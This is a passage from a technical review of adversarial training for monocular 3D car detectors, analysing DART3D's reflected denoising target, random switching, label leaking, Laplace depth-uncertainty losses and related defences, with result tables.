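5. On the other side, the detector trains on $x+\delta$ directly, as in standard adversarial training.

The residual loss is the distance between the denoised image and the target:

$$\ell_{res} = \big\|\,\big[(x+\delta) - R(x+\delta)\big] - (x-\delta)\,\big\| = \big\|\,2\delta - R(x+\delta)\,\big\|$$

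It reaches zero when $R(x+\delta) = 2\delta$, so the denoiser must learn to remove twice the perturbation. If IDP raises a pixel value from 120 to 123, the denoiser must subtract 6 to reach the target of 117. A conventional denoiser would subtract 3 to restore the original 120.

Both branches start from $x+\delta$, so neither the detector nor the denoiser receives a clean image in training, and the denoiser gets no practice at leaving an image unchanged. By contrast, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on batches of 32 images, half of them clean, and found that this worked better than perturbing the whole batch. Their classifier's clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%, but it gained almost no protection against multi-step attacks. They also found that a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only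 at that budget, so they drew a new budget for every image. DART3D keeps its budget at 3, so its denoiser is not trained on weaker perturbations.

### Why the target is easier than the clean image

To first order, a successful attack raises the detection loss $\mathcal{L}$ by the inner product $\delta^\top\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)$, and subtracting $\delta$ lowers it by the same amount:

$$\mathcal{L}(x-\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)$$

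If the attack raises the loss from 2.0 to 3.0, the target has a loss of about 1.0, so a perfect denoiser would give the detector an easier image than the original photograph. The detector would then train on two kinds of image, with the clean image halfway between them, which may be one reason why it still works on clean images at all.

The approximation is rougher for IDP than for an attack on the summed loss. In the earlier example with gradients of 0.9, −0.2 and −0.3, IDP lowers the pixel value by a net one step of 2, although the summed gradient is +0.4. The perturbation at that pixel lowers the summed loss by 0.8, and the target raises it by 0.8. The target is easier than the clean image only when all the pixels are taken together. The loss surface of a deep network also curves, so moving in the opposite direction can reduce the loss by less than the linear estimate, or not at all.

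Training on helpful perturbations has a precedent in image classification. In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) used PGD to lower the loss instead of raising it, producing "inverse adversarial examples" that make the true class more likely. They trained the classifier to give similar outputs for an adversarial image and its inverse counterpart. Earlier methods used the clean image's output as the reference, which does harm when the classifier gets the clean image wrong. The same argument might apply to a monocular detector, which misplaces many cars even in clean images.

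Dong and colleagues compare the classifier's outputs, whereas DART3D's residual loss compares pixels. The methods also find the easy image differently. Searching for a lower-loss version of each image takes about as much computation as the attack itself, so Dong and colleagues share one helpful perturbation among all images of a class. DART3D computes its target image with a subtraction, but nothing in the algorithm checks that this target has a lower loss.

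An older denoising defence helps to judge whether a pixel loss is a good choice. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, put a residual denoiser in front of an ImageNet classifier, with the clean image as its target. At a perturbation budget of 16, the version trained with a pixel loss cut the mean pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy under attack fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error grew from layer to layer in the classifier, and at the top it was nearly as large as the disturbance from the original attack. When they trained the denoiser to reduce the difference between the classifier's final outputs on the denoised and clean images instead, accuracy under the same attacks rose to 69.2%, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point, to 76.2%.

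The pixel denoiser removed only part of the perturbation, while the better denoiser tended to subtract more than the full perturbation and also made other changes to the image. Its output was farther from the clean image than the attacked image had been, and Liao and colleagues described it as an "anti-adversarial transformer". DART3D is explicitly designed to overshoot in this way.

The doubled target may also compensate for a weak denoiser. Suppose a network makes only half of the correction it is trained to make. If its target is the clean image, half of the perturbation remains. If its target is $x-\delta$, it removes half of $2\delta$ and outputs the clean image. A network that makes two thirds of the correction would leave a third of the perturbation in place with the first target. With the second, it would overshoot the clean image by a third of $\delta$, which to first order helps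 the detector.

However, the 2017 results overstate how safe a denoiser is. Liao and colleagues labelled some of their attacks white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word, since the attacker knew the classifier and ignored the denoiser. *AdvFilter* (2021) criticised their method for doing badly on very small perturbations. It also noted that Athalye and colleagues had found that several other defences that transform the input rely on gradient masking, which hides the useful gradient from the attacker but leaves the weakness in place.

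### Could the target give away the labels?

IDP computes $\delta$ from the true boxes and distances, so both the perturbed image and the target contain information about them. If the denoiser learns to recognise this information, it could do well under attack for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

Kurakin and colleagues discovered this problem in 2016 and named it label leaking. Their networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. A single gradient step computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and the networks had learned to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took several steps, presumably because the change was then less predictable.

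Later work complicated both remedies. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported the effect even for attacks built without true labels and treated it as a natural result of training on one-step examples. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that starting a one-step attack from a random point largely prevented the effect.

IDP starts randomly and takes several steps, so leaking is less likely than with plain FGSM. But if IDP uses the paper's three-step setting, the first two steps use other losses and only the last uses the depth loss, which is computed from the true depth. This makes it closer to the one-step case than one would expect from the number of steps.

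The target adds a second route for label leakage. The denoiser never receives the labels, but it must infer $\delta$ from $x+\delta$, and the loss rewards it for reversing the sign of $\delta$. If an evaluation also builds its attacks from true labels, a denoiser that succeeds turns every attack into a hint about the correct label, so accuracy under attack could exceed clean accuracy.

The published scores do not show this. On moderate cars, DART3D reaches an AP (R40) of 14.91 on clean images, 12.36 under FGSM (the attack most prone to leaking) and 8.00 under IDP. This rules out leaking on the scale that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet, but milder leaking can go unnoticed because the attack also lowers the score. In an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, although the error rate was still higher under attack than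 on clean images. Attacking DART3D with perturbations computed from its own predicted boxes would be a better check, because an attacker on the road has no ground truth either.

### "Uncertainty" means random switching

In most work on monocular detection, uncertainty is a statement of confidence. *GUPNet++*, for instance, propagates the uncertainty of its height estimates into the depth and derives from it a confidence that indicates how good each 3D detection is. DART3D's "uncertainty-based" learning has nothing to do with this. The random number does not depend on the image, so it carries no information about whether a car is hard to place or whether an attack is under way. (The spread from the detector's depth branch does not control the switch either.)

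Li and colleagues justify the random switch by its effect on the attacker. In their tests, the detector kept more accuracy when the attacker was wrong about whether the denoiser was on, which they attribute to uncertainty. They concede that a defender can hardly ensure that the attacker is wrong every time. Random switching at least prevents the attacker from being sure, provided that it also happens in deployment and not only in training. How well it protects against an attacker who knows about the random switching is a separate question.

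Switching the denoiser on at random may also act as data augmentation, because the detector trains on both denoised and raw perturbed inputs. A detector always trained with the denoiser on could come to depend on it and handle raw perturbations poorly.

Li and colleagues varied the threshold $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured moderate AP on clean images and under FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and IDP. They report consistent robustness over the whole range, with the best results below 0.5. If the random number is uniform between 0 and 1, the denoiser runs on about a tenth of the training images at one end of this range and about nine tenths at the other. The method apparently works about as well at both ends.

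This is hard to reconcile with the paper's component ablation, in which a denoiser without the switch scored 4.00 under IDP and the combination scored 8.00. A detector that uses its denoiser nine times out of ten is almost the same as one that always uses it, so most of the doubling would have to come from the remaining tenth. A small amount of randomness could conceivably do this, but a difference in how Li and colleagues trained or attacked the variants would also explain it.

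### Swapping the denoiser

Li and colleagues replaced the denoiser with two well-known ones to test how much its design matters. Noise2Noise (2018) trains on pairs of noisy images of the same scene. When the noise in the two images is independent, the network cannot predict the noise in its target, so its best output is the average, which is the clean image. Noise2Void (2019) needs only single noisy images. It hides a pixel and predicts it from its neighbours, assuming that the noise at neighbouring pixels is unrelated.

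DART3D's pair, $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$, resembles a Noise2Noise pair, but Noise2Noise requires the noise in the input and target to be independent. Here the target's noise is the exact negative of the input's, so a network that can estimate $\delta$ can learn to output $x-\delta$ instead of the clean average. An adversarial perturbation also violates Noise2Void's assumption that noise is independent across pixels, because the attack computes all its pixel changes together from the same gradient.

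These are the 2023 results for moderate cars, in AP (R40), with random switching in all three cases:

| Attack | Noise2Noise | Noise2Void | DART3D's denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 14.91 | 14.63 | 14.91 |
| FGSM | 11.83 | 12.70 | 12.36 |
| PGD | 7.99 | 9.71 | 9.27 |
| MI-FGSM | 7.98 | 9.08 | 9.73 |
| IDP | 6.46 | 7.86 | 8.00 |

DART3D's denoiser does best under MI-FGSM and IDP, and Noise2Void does best under FGSM and PGD. Across the three difficulty levels and four attacks, DART3D's denoiser leads in nine of twelve comparisons and Noise2Void in the other three. DART3D's lead is clearest on easy cars, where it ranges from 0.36 to 1.12 points. On moderate cars under IDP, the attack used in training, it leads Noise2Void by 0.14 points, far too little to establish a ranking without repeated runs.

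The unusual target therefore explains little of DART3D's robustness, if Li and colleagues trained the other two denoisers in the usual way. Noise2Void uses no target of the form $x-\delta$ and scores almost as high as the full method. Even Noise2Noise, at 6.46, is well above the 3.88 in the ablation for adversarial training with neither a denoiser nor a switch. The benefit seems to come from having some denoiser that does not always run.

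There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Noise2Noise and DART3D's denoiser have the same clean score to three decimals (14.910), although their scores on easy and hard cars differ. The paper also reports two different results for the full method on easy cars under IDP when boxes are compared from above, 18.63 in the denoiser comparison and 14.33 in the ablation. The figure for moderate cars is the same in both places. At least one of the easy figures must be a mistake or come from another run.

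### Denoising features instead of pixels

The amplification that Liao and colleagues observed suggests cleaning the signal later in the network. Two recent defences for BEV detectors do this by repairing the top-down feature map, leaving the camera images unchanged.

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the current map from the previous one and the vehicle's own motion. A second module compares this prediction with the map computed from the current, possibly attacked images, and takes from that map the details that fit the prediction. In training, the current images are always corrupted by FGSM, PGD, fog, excess brightness or lost frames, and the target is the feature map of the clean images. *RESBev* also uses a random draw, but the repair module always runs and the draw decides whether the previous images are clean or corrupted.

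They tested the method on BEVFormer beside BEVDiffuser, a 2025 method that denoises the map with a diffusion model. The attacks included one that they had kept out of training, C&W (the Carlini–Wagner attack), which searches for a damaging perturbation by numerical optimisation. The attacked NDS values are averages over three strengths:

| Attack | BEVFormer alone | With BEVDiffuser | With RESBev |
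|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.518 | 0.537 | 0.533 |
| FGSM | 0.301 | 0.443 | 0.502 |
| PGD | 0.282 | 0.409 | 0.502 |
| C&W (not in training) | 0.228 | 0.382 | 0.499 |

RESBev restores almost all of the accuracy lost to the attacks, including an unseen one, and lowers the speed only from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second. This is far better than any of the DART3D results, but there are reasons to doubt it. It is unclear from the paper whether the attacks' gradients passed through the added modules. In a related test, in which the network marks the area that vehicles cover, stronger PGD attacks lowered the undefended SimpleBEV model's overlap score from 15.4 to 11.3 to 9.0, as expected. With RESBev, the score rose from 30.8 to 31.7 to 32.4 as the attack budget grew from 1 to 4 grey levels. An attack on the whole system should do more damage with a larger budget, so these attacks probably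 did not target the repair modules.

Part of the resilience comes simply from the system's reliance on earlier frames. On BEVFormer, the prediction from the previous map alone scored 35.5 in the same kind of test, and adding the current images raised this only to 38.8. Perturbing the current images cannot do much harm to a detector that makes little use of them. When Zhuo and colleagues used PGD to corrupt every frame in a sequence of 50, the score of another model fell only from 31.5 to 30.8, although persistent attacks should be harder to withstand.

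*BFDM* (Wu, 2025), a master's thesis, adds two filters to the feature map of BEVFusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR. One averages similar features within small windows to suppress spikes, and the other uses attention over the whole map to restore its large-scale structure. Under a 20-step AutoPGD attack that Wu calls white-box, NDS rose from 0.322 to 0.512 and mAP from 0.190 to 0.449.

The clean scores also rose, with NDS going from 0.528 to 0.570 and mAP from 0.487 to 0.562. Gains this large suggest that the filters also made up for a weak starting model. Zhuo and colleagues report a clean NDS of 0.709 for their copy of BEVFusion, though the two configurations may differ. Because BEVFusion also uses LiDAR, the filter results may not carry over to camera-only detectors.

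Neither method uses DART3D's reflected target or switches a denoiser on and off, so neither is a test of the two ideas that set DART3D apart.

### No reviewed version, code or replication

*AdvMono3D* appeared as a preprint in September 2023. As of October 2026, there is no sign of a peer-reviewed version, public code, or an independent replication. Zhang and colleagues cited the preprint in their 2024 work on end-to-end driving but did not include DART3D among their baselines.

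The lack of code matters more than the lack of review, because with the code other researchers could rerun the comparison of denoisers several times and see whether the 0.14-point difference is more than noise. They could also check how the switch behaves at test time, which the argument from the attacker's uncertainty depends on.

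## What a predicted depth uncertainty does during adversarial training

The detector predicts a spread σ with each depth. Unlike DART3D's random switch, σ is meant to show how reliable the depth estimate is. A single loss trains the depth and σ, both in metres, and determines how much the detector learns from the cars that an attack has misplaced.

### The Laplace loss and the spread it favours

The loss assumes that the true depth follows a Laplace distribution around the predicted one, with standard deviation σ. This distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. If $e$ is the difference between predicted and true depth, the negative logarithm of the density is, up to a constant,

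$$\ell_{depth} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,|e|}{\sigma} + \log \sigma$$

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained the detector GUPNet with this loss in *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection*. *DID-M3D* (2022) makes the same assumption about its depths, and Li and colleagues follow it in DART3D. A large σ reduces how much an error adds to the first term but increases the second term, so the network cannot minimise the loss simply by predicting high uncertainty everywhere.

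For a fixed error, the best spread is where the derivative with respect to σ is zero:

$$-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,|e|}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^* = \sqrt{2}\,|e|$$

The derivative with respect to the predicted depth has magnitude $\sqrt{2}/\sigma$. This is the pull that one training example exerts on the depth estimate. At the best spread, it becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma^*} = \frac{1}{|e|}$$

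Once the predicted uncertainty σ has adapted to both errors, a depth error of 10 m produces a gradient on the predicted depth one tenth as large as an error of 1 m does. Under an absolute-error loss, the two gradients would be equal, and under a squared-error loss, the larger error would produce a gradient ten times as large.

Suppose that an attack suddenly moves a car's estimate from 1 m off to 10 m off. The table shows the pulls before and after σ catches up:

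| Depth error | Spread σ | Pull on the depth | Pull on σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.41 m (adapted) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 m | 1.41 m (not yet adapted) | 1.0 | 6.4, upwards |
| 10 m | 14.1 m (adapted) | 0.1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the loss pushes the network much harder to raise σ than to correct the depth. Raising σ to 14.1 m cuts the loss from 10.3 to 3.6. With σ unchanged, the network would have to correct 6.7 m of the 10 m depth error to reduce the loss by the same amount.

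### Protection from extreme errors, weak correction of the worst

For training on attacked images, this has an advantage and a drawback, both inferred from the formula rather than measured. The advantage is that training is more stable, because a few cars with very large depth errors caused by the attack cannot dominate an update and spoil the features that all the heads share. The drawback is that the errors a defence most needs to correct have the least influence on the depth estimate. The detector may learn to predict high uncertainty for an attacked car without learning to locate it more accurately.

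According to *GUPNet++*, giving high-σ examples less weight helps training on ill-posed quantities such as depth. If the weaker correction of these examples proved harmful under attack, developers could multiply each example's loss by its own σ and treat that factor as a constant in backpropagation. This would exactly cancel the σ in the gradient with respect to predicted depth, so every error would again be corrected equally strongly.

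The pull of $1/|e|$ also requires the network to predict which cars have large depth errors. If it cannot distinguish two groups of cars, it must give both the same σ, and the best value is $\sqrt{2}$ times their mean error. With equal numbers of 1 m and 10 m errors, the mean is 5.5 m and the pull is 0.18 for every car. Large and small errors then have equal influence, but each has less than a 1 m error normally would. DART3D perturbs every training image, which should raise σ for all cars. If the attack triples the average depth error, the pull of the depth loss falls to a third, while the 2D and 3D losses have no σ to reduce theirs.

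The training schedule may weaken the depth loss further. Li and colleagues use GUPNet's schedule, which multiplies each loss by a weight that depends on how well the network has learned the tasks that come before it:

$$w(t) = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1-\alpha(t)}$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch, $T$ is the total number of epochs, and $\alpha$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the detector has learned the earlier tasks, which for depth are 2D detection and 3D size. At epoch 35 of 140, the weight on the depth loss is 1 if the detector has mastered these tasks and 0.25 if it has not. An attack that keeps the 2D estimates unstable could therefore delay the learning of depth, although the weight still reaches 1 at the end of training.

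The attacker can also exploit σ. IDP's depth step raises this same loss, and when the error is already large, it can do so by shrinking σ. For a 10 m error with σ at 1.41 m, halving σ nearly doubles the loss, from 10.3 to 19.7. The attack therefore tends to produce images on which the detector is wrong and confident. Training on these images might teach the detector to keep σ large under attack, which ordinary training does little to encourage.

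### GUPNet derives the spread from the car's height

Lu and colleagues did not want the network to guess σ freely, because the geometry already determines much of it. GUPNet predicts a car's real height with its own spread $\sigma_h$ and passes that through the pinhole formula. With focal length $f$ and a 2D box $h$ pixels tall, the spread of the projected depth is

$$\sigma_p = \frac{f\,\sigma_h}{h}$$

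The network then adds a learned correction to the depth. This correction has a spread $\sigma_b$ of its own, and the two combine as independent errors:

$$\sigma_d = \sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

With KITTI's focal length of 721 pixels and a height spread of 0.1 m, an average car has a $\sigma_p$ of 1.3 m at 20 m, 2.6 m at 40 m and 3.9 m at 60 m. These values agree with examples from Lu and colleagues, where a 0.1 m height error shifted a car by up to 4 m.

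The formula does not account for uncertainty in $h$, the height of the 2D box. Lu and colleagues concentrate on the 3D height because 2D detection is relatively accurate, which is reasonable for clean images. But an attacker can make 2D detection inaccurate, and IDP's first step targets the 2D loss. Making the box of a car at 40 m one pixel shorter increases the car's estimated depth by about 1.5 m but raises $\sigma_p$ only from 2.6 to 2.7 m, so only $\sigma_b$ could reflect the error.

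*DID-M3D* instead splits the depth into the distance to the visible surface and the remaining distance to the car's centre. It predicts both distances and a spread for each on a 7 × 7 grid over the car, then combines the spreads by the same square-root rule. DART3D takes its head design from GUPNet but trains the 3D size with a plain absolute-error loss, so it is unclear whether its σ includes a height term.

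### A larger spread lowers the detection score

GUPNet also uses σ when it ranks its detections. The score of a 3D box is

$$p_{3d} = p_{2d}\, e^{-\sigma_d}$$

where $p_{2d}$ is the confidence of the 2D detection. A σ of 0.5 m multiplies the score by 0.61 and a σ of 1.41 m by 0.24. At 14.1 m, less than a millionth of the score remains. *DID-M3D* likewise multiplies the 2D confidence by a depth confidence.

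Average precision (AP) depends on this ranking, so σ can change AP even if the boxes stay the same. Suppose a detector predicts one box for each of 100 cars, and an attack misplaces half of the boxes. If the misplaced boxes have the lowest scores, precision stays at 100% up to a recall of 50%, and AP is 50%. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, precision is about 50% over the same range, and AP is about 25%.

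In this example, predicted uncertainty could therefore double AP under attack without changing the depth error. For a vehicle, a low confidence score on a misplaced car is better than a high one, but software that discards low-scoring boxes would then miss the car. An evaluation would have to report depth error in metres alongside AP to distinguish better ranking from better depth estimates.

### FCOS3D and PGD-Det under attack

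Xie and colleagues (2024) provide the nearest measurement on camera detectors. They tested FCOS3D and PGD-Det, neither of which had adversarial training. PGD-Det builds on FCOS3D by adding uncertainty modelling and a graph that passes depth information between the objects in a scene. In the averages given earlier, PGD-Det was slightly ahead both on clean images (NDS 0.409 against 0.395) and under attack (0.144 against 0.134). Its lead was slightly smaller under attack, and both detectors kept about a third of their clean score.

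The results for individual attacks are less even than these averages:

| Attack | FCOS3D, NDS | PGD-Det, NDS | FCOS3D, mAP | PGD-Det, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, class | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Pixels, location | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Patch, class | 0.123 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| Patch, location | 0.130 | 0.162 | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| Patch from another model | 0.228 | 0.244 | 0.183 | 0.197 |

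Xie and colleagues write that better depth estimation makes PGD-Det more robust across all attack types. This holds for mAP but not for NDS, where PGD-Det gained almost nothing under the pixel attack on location, which is closest to an attack on depth, and did worse than FCOS3D under the class patch. Since PGD-Det has two additions and also did better on clean images, its lead cannot be attributed to predicted uncertainty.

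### Uncertainty with adversarial training in LiDAR detection

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with predicted uncertainty, but for vehicles that share LiDAR data. Their method, TUQCP, adds a head that predicts a spread for each corner of a bounding box. They tested it on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, by perturbing the data sent by two of six participants.

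TUQCP uses a Gaussian loss in place of the Laplace one:

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

TUQCP's uncertainty loss is lowest when the predicted spread equals $|e|$, and at that spread its gradient on the prediction again has size $1/|e|$. But TUQCP also keeps the detector's ordinary box loss, so a badly placed box still receives a full correction. In DART3D, the Laplace loss is the only one that trains the depth.

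After training, TUQCP uses conformal prediction to enlarge the spreads until the resulting intervals contain 90% of the true values in a validation set. The intervals keep this coverage on new data only if the new data resemble the validation data, which they may not under an unfamiliar attack.

These are the results for DiscoNet, a detector that fuses features from several vehicles, in AP at an overlap of 0.5:

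| Version of DiscoNet | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.8 | 25.3 |
| With uncertainty head | 68.8 | 40.9 |
| With uncertainty head and adversarial training | – | 45.1 |
| Full TUQCP | 54.5 | 47.7 |

The uncertainty head alone raised AP under attack by 15.7 points, and adversarial training added only another 4.2. This is the best available evidence that learning a spread can make a detector more robust on its own. However, Huang and colleagues did not test adversarial training without the head, so the table does not show how much the head adds to it. Their reported improvement of 80% compares full TUQCP with detectors that have no defence. The benefit was also smaller for a detector that uses data from a single vehicle, whose AP rose from 22.5 to 31.5.

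Other results cast doubt on whether the spreads work as intended. The Gaussian loss under attack averages 467 for full TUQCP, whereas a well-fitted σ would give about 0.5 for a 1 m error. Unless a few extreme misses inflate that average, typical errors are tens of times larger than the predicted spread. The increase from 45.1 to 47.7 is also odd, because rescaling all spreads by a common factor should not move any box. Variation between training runs may explain it.

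The attacks may also have been weak where it matters most for depth. AP was 54.1 under an attack on the box coordinates, almost the same as with no attack. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, AP was higher under this attack than without it (49.3 against 46.6). None of the attacks tried to make the spreads smaller.

### Test-time adaptation to natural corruptions

Some methods use uncertainty after training, when the detector meets conditions it has not learned. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization*, propose DUO, which keeps updating a monocular detector's weights on incoming unlabelled images. They found that the average depth spread, σ, rose steadily as they added stronger Gaussian noise to KITTI images. However, σ may not rise under an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker can choose one that keeps it small.

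Reducing this spread directly did not work. The detectors combine several depth heads in an average that gives more weight to those with low uncertainty. One head estimates depth without any geometric constraint, and its spread shrank much faster than the others', so it dominated the average. If each weight is proportional to $1/\sigma$, for example, a head whose spread drops to a tenth of that of two others receives 83% of the weight. Without labels, a head can lower its $\sigma$ without reducing its error. Labels prevent this in adversarial training, because a small $\sigma$ with a large error makes the loss very high.

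Hu and colleagues instead require neighbouring surface points to have similar orientations in the depth map, in regions where the detector classifies the object with high confidence. They pair this with a loss for uncertain class predictions. Their method, DUO, improved AP (R40) for cars by 2.2 points on average across 13 types of corruption on KITTI. It also outperformed earlier adaptation methods by 18% on average when nuScenes images changed between day and night or sun and rain. These tests used natural corruptions, so they provide little evidence about perturbations that an attacker optimises against the detector.

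### The missing comparison

None of these works trains the same camera detector adversarially with and without a predicted depth uncertainty. Li and colleagues' ablation removes the denoiser and the random switch but keeps the Laplace loss in every version. At least three of the four adversarially trained detectors they compare with DART3D (GUPNet, MonoDLE and *DID-M3D*) also predict depth uncertainty. *GUPNet++* measures what its uncertainty components contribute, but only on clean KITTI images.

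A direct test would train the same detector twice on the same attacks, once with the Laplace loss and once with a plain absolute-error loss. Scoring the Laplace version with and without the factor $e^{-\sigma}$ would then separate the effect on ranking from the effect on the depth itself. At least one attack would need to raise the depth error while keeping σ low.

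## Making the depth estimate itself robust

Another approach is to train a network so that its depth estimates withstand attacks. The best-documented attempt is for monocular depth estimators, which predict a distance for every pixel of an image but do not detect objects. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) described it more fully.

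### Rebuilding one view from another

Monodepth2, the network they used most, learns depth from pairs of images without any measured distances. When two cameras stand a distance $b$ apart, a point at distance $z$ appears in their images with a shift of

$$d = \frac{f\,b}{z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length. The network predicts the depth of one image. The program uses this depth to work out where each pixel should appear in the other image, and copies the colour it finds there. If the depth is right, the copy looks like the first image, and the remaining difference is the training loss. For any two camera positions, the pixel $p_t$ in the first image corresponds to

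$$p_s \sim K\,T\,D(p_t)\,K^{-1}p_t$$

in the second, where $D$ is the predicted depth, $K$ describes the camera and $T$ the movement from one position to the other.

KITTI's two cameras are 0.54 m apart, so at a focal length of 721 pixels, a car 7 m away shifts by about 56 pixels between their images. If an attack makes the network estimate 13 m, the program calculates a shift of only 30 pixels. It then copies colours from 26 pixels away from the correct position, and the rebuilt car is visibly distorted.

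Cheng and colleagues turn this into adversarial training as follows:

1. Take two neighbouring views of a street and paste a photograph of a car into both, as if a flat board of the car's real size stood 5 to 10 m away, turned by up to 30 degrees.
2. Perturb the car in one view so that the network overestimates its distance.
3. Let the network predict depth from the perturbed view.
4. With this depth, rebuild the clean version of that view from the other view, which is also clean.
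5. Train the network to reduce the difference between the rebuilt view and the clean one.

The perturbed pixels serve only as input to the depth network. Both images in the loss are clean, so the attack can increase the loss only by making the depth wrong.

Neither the attack nor the training against it needs depth labels. The attack pushes the inverse of the predicted depth towards zero, which makes the car look farther away whatever its true distance. Working without labels also removes one route by which they could leak into the perturbation. The training uses the second view in place of labels. Cheng and colleagues worried that a network trained without true depths might learn estimates that are robust but wrong. The reconstruction discourages this because a wrong distance implies a wrong shift between the views.

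The distance to the pasted car is known because the program sets it. That distance determines where the car appears in the second view, so the image pair carries the same information as a distance label. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately pasted the car as if the cameras were only 0.27 m apart, the pair implied twice the intended distance, and the car's outline in the depth map became blurred.

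The reconstruction is much less sensitive to errors at long range. At 40 m, an error of 1.5 m changes the shift by only about a third of a pixel. Cheng and colleagues got the best results by training with cars pasted at 5 to 10 m, even though they tested at 5 to 30 m. They say an attack on a distant car covers too few pixels to make a strong training example. Neither the training nor the tests covered cars beyond 30 m, where a detector's depth estimates are least reliable.

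### A few pixels, changed without limit

Most adversarial training restricts how much each pixel value may change. Cheng and colleagues instead limit the number of changed pixels (the $L_0$ norm) to a tenth of the object's image and let each pixel change by any amount. They chose this limit to model printed patches, which cover only part of a real car but need strong colours to work in varying light and from varying distances and angles.

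A count of changed pixels gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because the count stays the same until a change reaches exactly zero. The attack therefore uses a smooth substitute. For each pixel, it represents a brightening and a darkening by separate variables $b$ and charges each of them

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b/\gamma)+1\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how abruptly the charge rises. The charge climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off, so once a pixel has changed noticeably, changing it further costs almost nothing. The optimiser ends up with a few strongly altered pixels and leaves the rest alone.

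Cheng and colleagues also trained on PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels. This is more than eight times the budget in DART3D, but the perturbation covers only the pasted object.

### From 6.08 m to 0.25 m

They compared their reconstruction loss with two alternatives. The supervised baseline uses the original network's depth estimate for the clean image as the training target for the attacked one. The contrastive baseline trains the network's encoder to produce similar features for the clean and attacked images. Pairing each of the three losses with each of the two kinds of perturbation gave six versions, each fine-tuned for three epochs, which took about ten hours on one GPU.

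The table gives the 2023 results for Monodepth2, in metres. The first two rows are errors against the true depth on clean KITTI images. The other rows show how far an attack moved the network's depth estimate from its estimate for the same scene without the attack, averaged over 100 backgrounds. The fractions are the shares of the object's pixels that the attack could change.

| Test | Undefended | L0, reconstruction | L0, supervised | L0, contrastive | PGD, reconstruction | PGD, supervised | PGD, contrastive |
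|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, mean absolute | 2.125 | 2.160 | 2.162 | 3.218 | 2.169 | 2.153 | 3.217 |
| Clean, root mean square | 4.631 | 4.819 | 4.648 | 6.372 | 4.818 | 4.637 | 6.083 |
| L0, 1/20 | 4.71 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| L0, 1/10 | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| L0, 1/5 | 8.83 | 0.34 | 1.59 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.72 | 1.11 |
| L0, 1/3 | 9.99 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 2.65 | 4.32 | 4.09 | 1.75 |
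| PGD, 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 1.29 | 6.61 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 12.74 | 1.38 | 1.64 | 2.66 |
| PGD, 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 20.14 | 3.81 | 5.04 | 3.97 |
| Patch | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 | 6.40 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

An attack on a tenth of the car's pixels shifted the undefended model's depth estimate by 6.08 m and the hardened model's by 0.25 m. The hardened model combined reconstruction training with L0 perturbations. In their summary, Cheng and colleagues compare its result with 1.18 m for supervised training, but that model was trained on PGD perturbations. The shift was 0.94 m with supervised training on L0 perturbations and 0.82 m with reconstruction training on PGD perturbations, so both the training method and the type of perturbation matter.

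L0 training also protects against PGD much better than PGD training protects against L0 attacks. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, the L0-trained network had a slightly larger depth error than the PGD-trained one (1.53 m against 1.38 m), and at 0.2 its error was smaller. When the attacker could change a third of the pixels by any amount, the PGD-trained network was off by 4.32 m and the L0-trained one by 0.52 m. Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong PGD attacks resemble L0 attacks because both change pixels by large amounts. DART3D trains on changes of at most 3 grey levels, so by this reasoning it should give little protection against a patch.

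When Cheng and colleagues repeated supervised training with true depths, the error under the 1/10 attack fell only from 0.94 to 0.75 m, so poor labels do not explain the method's weak results. They think reconstruction does better because it keeps the loss the network was designed for. This is a reason for caution about detectors like DART3D's, which learn depth from labels alone. IDP attacks the depth loss on every third training step, but this adds no geometric constraint.

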